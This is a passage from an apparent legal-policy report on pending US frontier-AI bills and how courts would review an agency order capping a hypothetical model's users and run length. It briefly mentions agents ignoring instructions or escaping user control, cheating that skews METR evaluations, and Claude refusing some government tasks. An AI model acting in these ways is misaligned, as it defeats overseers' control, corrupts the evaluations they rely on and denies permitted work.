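Trahan has since changed her position on preemption. On 19 November she released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal act. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Somebody would have to decide which state laws are "more protective", a question raised in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). For example, a state law with stricter audits but slower incident reporting than the federal act would be hard to rank.

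The bill may also lose its Republican author, Obernolte, over the revision. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that he had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

None of the four proposals had become law by 1 December 2026. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors in mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Gottheimer and Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. Anthropic's text was still a private draft. Any bill that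 has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lieu wants his bill passed before that date.

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. Lieu, who will become chair of the House Democratic caucus in January, has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and now proposes independently verified federal safety standards. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and have proposed prohibiting the release of superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until a new federal agency exists.

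President Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI development, can veto any of these bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member voted and all Democrats were in favour, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Each of the three House bills has at least one Republican sponsor, but a Republican who sponsors an emergency power would not necessarily vote for the floor that Trahan now wants.

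## Constitutional and statutory limits that courts would apply

Whichever statute an agency used to limit a frontier model, the developer could challenge the order in court. Suppose an agency restricted OpenAI's Astra to a list of approved organisations and limited each run to four hours. OpenAI, which needed no licence to sell Astra, sues in Washington. It could argue that the agency lacked the power to issue the order, gave poor reasons, acted before hearing the company, restricted speech and took property without paying. The court could overturn all or part of the order on any of the first four grounds. If OpenAI won on the fifth, it would normally receive compensation and the order would stay in force.

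### Statutory power after *Loper Bright*

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges had for forty years accepted any permissible agency reading of a silent or ambiguous statute that the agency administered. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still consider the agency's view. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that the weight of that view depends on how thoroughly the agency studied the question, how well it reasoned and whether it has been consistent. An agency that interpreted an old statute to cover AI models for the first time could not claim consistency.

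Agencies keep some discretion under *Loper Bright*. If Congress tells an agency to impose "appropriate" limits, the agency chooses the limit, and the judge decides how far its discretion extends and whether the agency used it reasonably.

Independent judgment also doesn't make the result predictable. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three D.C. Circuit judges decided that a 2018 procurement act allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress was worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, not about an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

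A second rule, the major questions doctrine, makes vague statutes even harder to rely on. It requires an agency that claims a power of great economic or political significance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a statute let the Environmental Protection Agency base limits for power stations on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency read this as allowing a plan to move electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Court did not believe that Congress would have delegated such a large decision in those words.

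In *NFIB v. OSHA*, decided the same year, the Court blocked a vaccination rule covering 84 million workers, which the workplace safety agency had issued under its general power to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions". But on the same day, in *Biden v. Missouri*, the Court let the health secretary require vaccination for staff at hospitals that take federal money, under a clause about patients' health and safety. The secretary had long set conditions for those hospitals, including rules on infection. So a general clause can support a new measure if it resembles what the agency has long required of the same organisations, but no agency has such a history with frontier models.

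The Court returned to the subject in February 2026 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets him "regulate" importation, to impose tariffs on nearly every trading partner. Six Justices held that the act does not authorise tariffs. Only three of them, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

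Roberts rejected an exception for emergency statutes, and considered it significant that no president had used this one for tariffs in half a century. OpenAI could make the same argument against an agency that used an old emergency power to cap a model for the first time. The government could answer that only three Justices supported this part of the opinion, but that answer is weaker than it looks. The three dissenters had all joined the majority in *West Virginia*, and the foreign affairs exception they wanted would not help the government defend an order that limits American customers.

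Another part of the tariff ruling helps the government. Its lawyers had argued that a statute that lets the president compel or prohibit imports must also allow measures in between. The Supreme Court replied that a tariff is not a milder ban, because it raises revenue and so differs in kind. A four-hour limit raises no revenue and forbids only some uses of Astra, so it fits the government's argument much better. OpenAI would cite the methadone and shock-device cases, in which the FDA made a similar argument and lost.

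The government's best answer to a major questions challenge is that an order to one company about one model is a small matter. A court would probably also consider how much power the agency's reading of the statute would give it. If that reading would let the agency choose the users of every AI model, it would affect the whole industry. Mark and Scher have no doubt that a scheme of government approval for AI models would raise a major question, and they note that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They conclude that no existing agency could run such a scheme without a new statute.

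The order would therefore probably fail under a general safety clause in a law written for another purpose. It would have a better chance under an AI statute that let the agency issue "orders necessary for the safe operation of frontier models", because Congress would plainly have meant the agency to regulate AI. OpenAI would then dispute the meaning of "safe", as the pharmacists did over methadone, and argue that the user list protects against criminals, not against danger to the company's customers. The four-hour limit would be easier to defend if the agency were concerned about agents that ignore their instructions.

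An express power to limit "the classes of user and the length of runs" would settle most of this. *Loper Bright* would then favour the government, because a judge interpreting the statute independently would have to enforce those words. The remaining disputes would be about details, such as whether a user who saves the work and restarts has begun a new run. OpenAI could also argue that Congress had given away its legislative power, but the Constitution requires only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and an instruction to prevent serious cyberattacks would very likely be enough.

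Even a successful legal challenge may take a long time to lift an order. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the lower courts paused their own rulings against the tariffs, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court decided the case.

### Reasons and evidence

An agency with the power to cap Astra must also use it reasonably. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the federal road safety agency had dropped a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts, because carmakers planned to fit belts that passengers could easily detach. The Supreme Court ruled that the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags. It also said that a decision is normally arbitrary if the agency considers factors that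 Congress did not intend, ignores an important aspect of the problem, contradicts its own evidence or gives an implausible explanation.

In OpenAI's trials, Astra broke into a hardened kernel within 12 hours and took 29 hours to produce its first working attack on a browser. A four-hour limit does not follow from either figure, so the agency would have to show how it got from 12 hours to four, perhaps by allowing for better tools, and why it chose that allowance. It would also have to address obvious alternatives, such as requiring a person's approval every four hours instead of a hard stop.

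The order's list of vetted organisations and its four-hour limit could undermine each other. If the agency has vetted every organisation on the list, OpenAI will ask why they also need the limit. The agency might answer that vetting does nothing about an agent that escapes its user's control. That is a good reason, but the agency must state it in the order, because a court judges an agency on the reasons it gave at the time, not on those its lawyers think of later.

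The agency may reject the developer's evaluation if it explains why. Suppose government testers got a break-in after five hours. A court would ask:

- whether they tested the configuration that OpenAI sells, with the same tools and number of agents
- how many attempts they made, and how many failed
- whether OpenAI had a chance to comment on the method
- how the agency dealt with contrary results, such as Irregular's finding of no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

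Better elicitation would be a sound reason to prefer the government's figure. A bare preference for the more alarming number would not.

Judges give agencies more latitude on technical predictions than on the meaning of statutes. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the nuclear regulator's assumption that permanently buried waste would release no radiation, and said that courts should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), it held that agencies generally need not commission their own studies. An agency could therefore rely on OpenAI's own tests to justify a cap, provided it acknowledged the gaps in them.

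The Anthropic ruling shows that some judges will require little justification from the government on national security. The Pentagon excluded Claude after Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The majority found "ample support" for treating the model as a security risk, partly because Claude had refused some government tasks. Anthropic had since resolved those refusals. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) points out that the government had also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version after deployment. The court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send out updates. However, the Pentagon was choosing its own supplier, and an agency that controls what OpenAI sells to everyone else should expect closer scrutiny.

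The June executive order calls for a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, so an agency might rely on a score that OpenAI cannot fully see. Judges can read classified material in private, as the D.C. Circuit did in *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), when it upheld the revocation of foreign pilots' certificates on security grounds. But a judge who reads only one side's technical evidence may not notice that the testers gave Astra tools that no customer has.

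The agency would be safer if it published a summary of the configuration, the type of target and the success rate, and kept only the exploits secret. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court similarly relied on the public record, without using the government's classified evidence, when it upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market.

### Limits imposed before a hearing

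The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law, which usually means notice and some kind of hearing. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much process is due, and when, by weighing three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistaken decision and the value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the burden of providing those safeguards. In that case, the Court allowed officials to stop a man's disability benefits before a full hearing because he could contest the decision in writing first and get a hearing later.

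OpenAI would first have to show that it had a legally protected interest at stake, such as a licence. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without a hearing on whether he might have been at fault. OpenAI has no licence for Astra, so it would rely on its contracts and existing business. It also could not use the notice rule in 5 U.S.C. § 558(c), which applies to licence holders.

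Both sides would have a point about the private interest. The order leaves Astra on sale to listed organisations, so OpenAI loses less than it would under a ban. But revenue lost to a mistaken order is hard to recover from the government, and customers may suffer too. Legion, for example, claimed that losing Anthropic's Fable 5 threatened its survival.

The risk of error weighs in OpenAI's favour. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. A developer is well placed to spot a mistake of that kind, and even two days of written argument could prevent one.

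Whether the agency could impose a limit before holding a hearing would therefore depend largely on urgency. Courts have let officials act first in real emergencies since at least *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), in which the city wanted to destroy rotten poultry before its owner could be heard. If the agency had evidence that criminals were using long Astra runs against hospitals that week, it could impose the limit the same day. If it relied on a system card that OpenAI had published three months earlier, a judge would wonder why it could not wait another week.

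The government can strengthen its case by offering a prompt hearing after it imposes a limit. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a horse failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted the suspension without a prior hearing, but found a due process violation because the state did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards. The trainer could have served all 15 days before getting a decision. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary up to 30 days to decide after a developer applies for a hearing. A court would be more likely to tolerate that delay for a four-hour limit than for a complete shutdown.

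The agency would also have to disclose enough for OpenAI to respond. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company had to give up wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to rebut it. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic lost its due process claim in September because the Pentagon had promptly given it notice and reasons and let it contest the decision.

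Customers who lost access would probably have no right to a hearing about the order against OpenAI. The Supreme Court held in *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980) that residents of a nursing home had no right to a hearing when the government withdrew the home's certification, because the decision affected them only indirectly. An organisation that applied for a place on the list and was refused would have a better claim, because that decision would affect it directly.

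### Free speech

The First Amendment would protect OpenAI and its users only if the order restricts speech, and the courts have not settled whether a model's output is speech. A federal court in Orlando considered the question in 2025, in a suit by the mother of a boy who killed himself after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. According to the free-speech organisation FIRE, the judge was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech. The case then settled (Lyons, 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*). OpenAI now faces the issue in suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. One widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and that the First Amendment is no defence (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In late November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended claims, arguing that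 established law does not recognise them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

There are two main arguments for giving AI output First Amendment protection. The first concerns listeners. *AI + 1A* (Bartholdi, 2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office before they could receive foreign communist propaganda. The second is that developers make editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's guardrails. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) also warns that without protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people.

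These arguments are convincing for a chatbot that explains history or helps someone write an essay, but less so for an agent that breaks into a server, where nobody reads the output before it takes effect. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* accepts that a search engine, an AI companion and an agent that acts in the world may raise different questions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* imagines that Stephen Thaler, a real inventor who has gone to court over copyright in machine-made works, tells a system of AI agents to bring down politicians who want to regulate AI and leaves every later choice to it. The institute asks whether the law should protect output to which no person has made a meaningful expressive contribution.

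The government's best reply avoids the question by saying that the order limits what Astra does, whatever it says. Courts have accepted this distinction for computer code:

- In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a mathematician wanted to publish the source code of his encryption program. A Ninth Circuit panel held that the government's licence requirement was an unlawful restraint on speech, but confined its ruling to source code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and never issued a new one.
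- *Junger v. Daley* (2000) also treated encryption source code as speech, but the Sixth Circuit said that judges should take account of what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for controlling it.
- In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that code is speech and still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's function.
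- *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022) concerned a researcher who wanted to publish code for getting round digital locks. The D.C. Circuit found that the ban on such tools might make some expression harder, but that expression was "not the statute's target".

The last ruling matters most for a case in Washington. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to a law aimed at function, so the government must show an important interest and must not restrict much more speech than that interest requires. If the law is aimed at a subject or opinion, they apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule, and the government usually loses. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court assumed that the law requiring the app's sale restricted speech, applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress was worried about data collection, and upheld the law.

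The four-hour limit should get intermediate scrutiny because it applies regardless of content, whether the system is writing a poem or an exploit. Most people who ask Astra a question get their answer within minutes, well under the limit. OpenAI's best objection would be that the limit is too broad, because it also stops a historian's long search through archives. The agency could meet that objection by applying the limit only to agents that can act on outside networks.

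The list of approved users is more likely to be struck down. As written, it would let officials decide who may ask Astra anything at all, which resembles the arrangement in *Lamont*. A system that requires permission to speak or listen generally needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and Mark and Scher add that the government must carry the burden of justifying a refusal. They think an approval scheme for AI could meet these conditions. A rule that reserved exploit-writing for organisations with security staff and a record of lawful testing would have a good chance of being upheld, but there would be very little chance for one that let officials approve "suitable" users.

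A limit on cyber tools also differs from a limit on topics. An order that stopped Astra from producing working exploits for ordinary customers would be close to the order in *Corley*. If the agency instead prohibited Astra from discussing software vulnerabilities, the order would restrict a subject that security researchers write about every day, and a court would apply strict scrutiny. The two kinds of limit are not always easy to separate, because a good explanation of a flaw may give a reader most of what they need to write an exploit.

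Even a content-based rule might survive if the danger is grave enough. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed the government to prohibit training designated terrorist groups in peaceful methods of resolving disputes, even without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think this precedent fits instructions for biological weapons better than it fits more speculative fears about loss of control. Stretching the case much further would be a mistake, because it concerned help given to named terrorist groups, and most of Astra's customers have no ties to any such group.

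Classifiers would be the hardest measure for the government to impose. Anthropic can block harmless requests as a safety margin because the First Amendment does not bind private companies. If an agency ordered the same margin, every harmless question blocked would be evidence that the rule restricts too much speech. An agency would do better to limit both the rate of missed exploit requests and the rate of wrongly blocked harmless requests, as China's pass marks do.

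Lyons (2026) argues in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that the main question is what a regulation seeks to do and how it affects speech. A court can therefore strike down an order because of the agency's motive, even if the agency otherwise had the power to make it. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government's separate designation of Anthropic under a defence procurement statute was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public comments on AI. A month later, the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. If the agency capped Astra a week after Sam Altman criticised the agency, OpenAI would cite the timing as evidence of retaliation.

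Rules that require developers to publish evaluations may be challenged under the First Amendment, which also limits the government's power to make companies speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes California as an early test case. Without published evaluations, a regulator would find it much harder to set a cap, although a confidential report to the agency might raise fewer objections than a public one.

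### Property

Finally, OpenAI would claim that the order takes its property. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when a regulation goes so far that it counts as a taking. The Supreme Court's rules on demanding property in exchange for a permit would not apply, because the order demands nothing from OpenAI.

The usual test comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower on top of it, and the city refused permission because the terminal was a landmark. The Court considered the economic effect on the owner, how far the refusal interfered with the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action. It found no taking, because the owner could keep using the terminal as it had for 65 years and earn a reasonable return.

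OpenAI would probably lose under that test. It could still sell Astra to everyone on the list and offer runs of up to four hours. The order would not give the model to anyone else, and it would aim to prevent harm. A ban on some sales is also not a taking by itself. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders could no longer sell artefacts made with eagle feathers, even those they had owned before the law changed. The Court refused compensation because the traders could still keep and exhibit the artefacts.

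The claim would be stronger if the agency left almost every customer off the list. OpenAI spent heavily on Astra when no law required a licence, and could argue that it had no reason to expect officials to choose its customers. The government would reply that Congress had been debating licences for frontier AI since 2023, and that the Supreme Court has long warned sellers of commercial goods to expect new regulation.

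Companies with licences usually do worse in claims for compensation, because they have lost something the government gave them. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), officials cancelled permits to import assault rifles, and in *American Pelagic Fishing v. United States* (2004), Congress cancelled the permits of a ship that its owner had converted at great expense to catch herring and mackerel. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most such claims, refused compensation in both cases because neither company had a right to import rifles or fish in federal waters without the government's permission. OpenAI has no licence, so it is in a stronger position on this point.

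Customers would be unlikely to receive compensation. During the First World War, the government requisitioned all of a steelmaker's steel plate, and a company with a valuable contract to buy some of it sued for its loss. The Supreme Court held in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it. A company that had built its product on Astra would be in a similar position.

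The government could still become liable by promising too much. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the pesticide company had a possible claim for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, because the law then guaranteed confidentiality. A licence that promised OpenAI a fixed level of capability for five years might likewise give the company a claim if the government later cut that level. The Monticello reactor's licence avoided that risk by making the reactor subject to future orders from the start.
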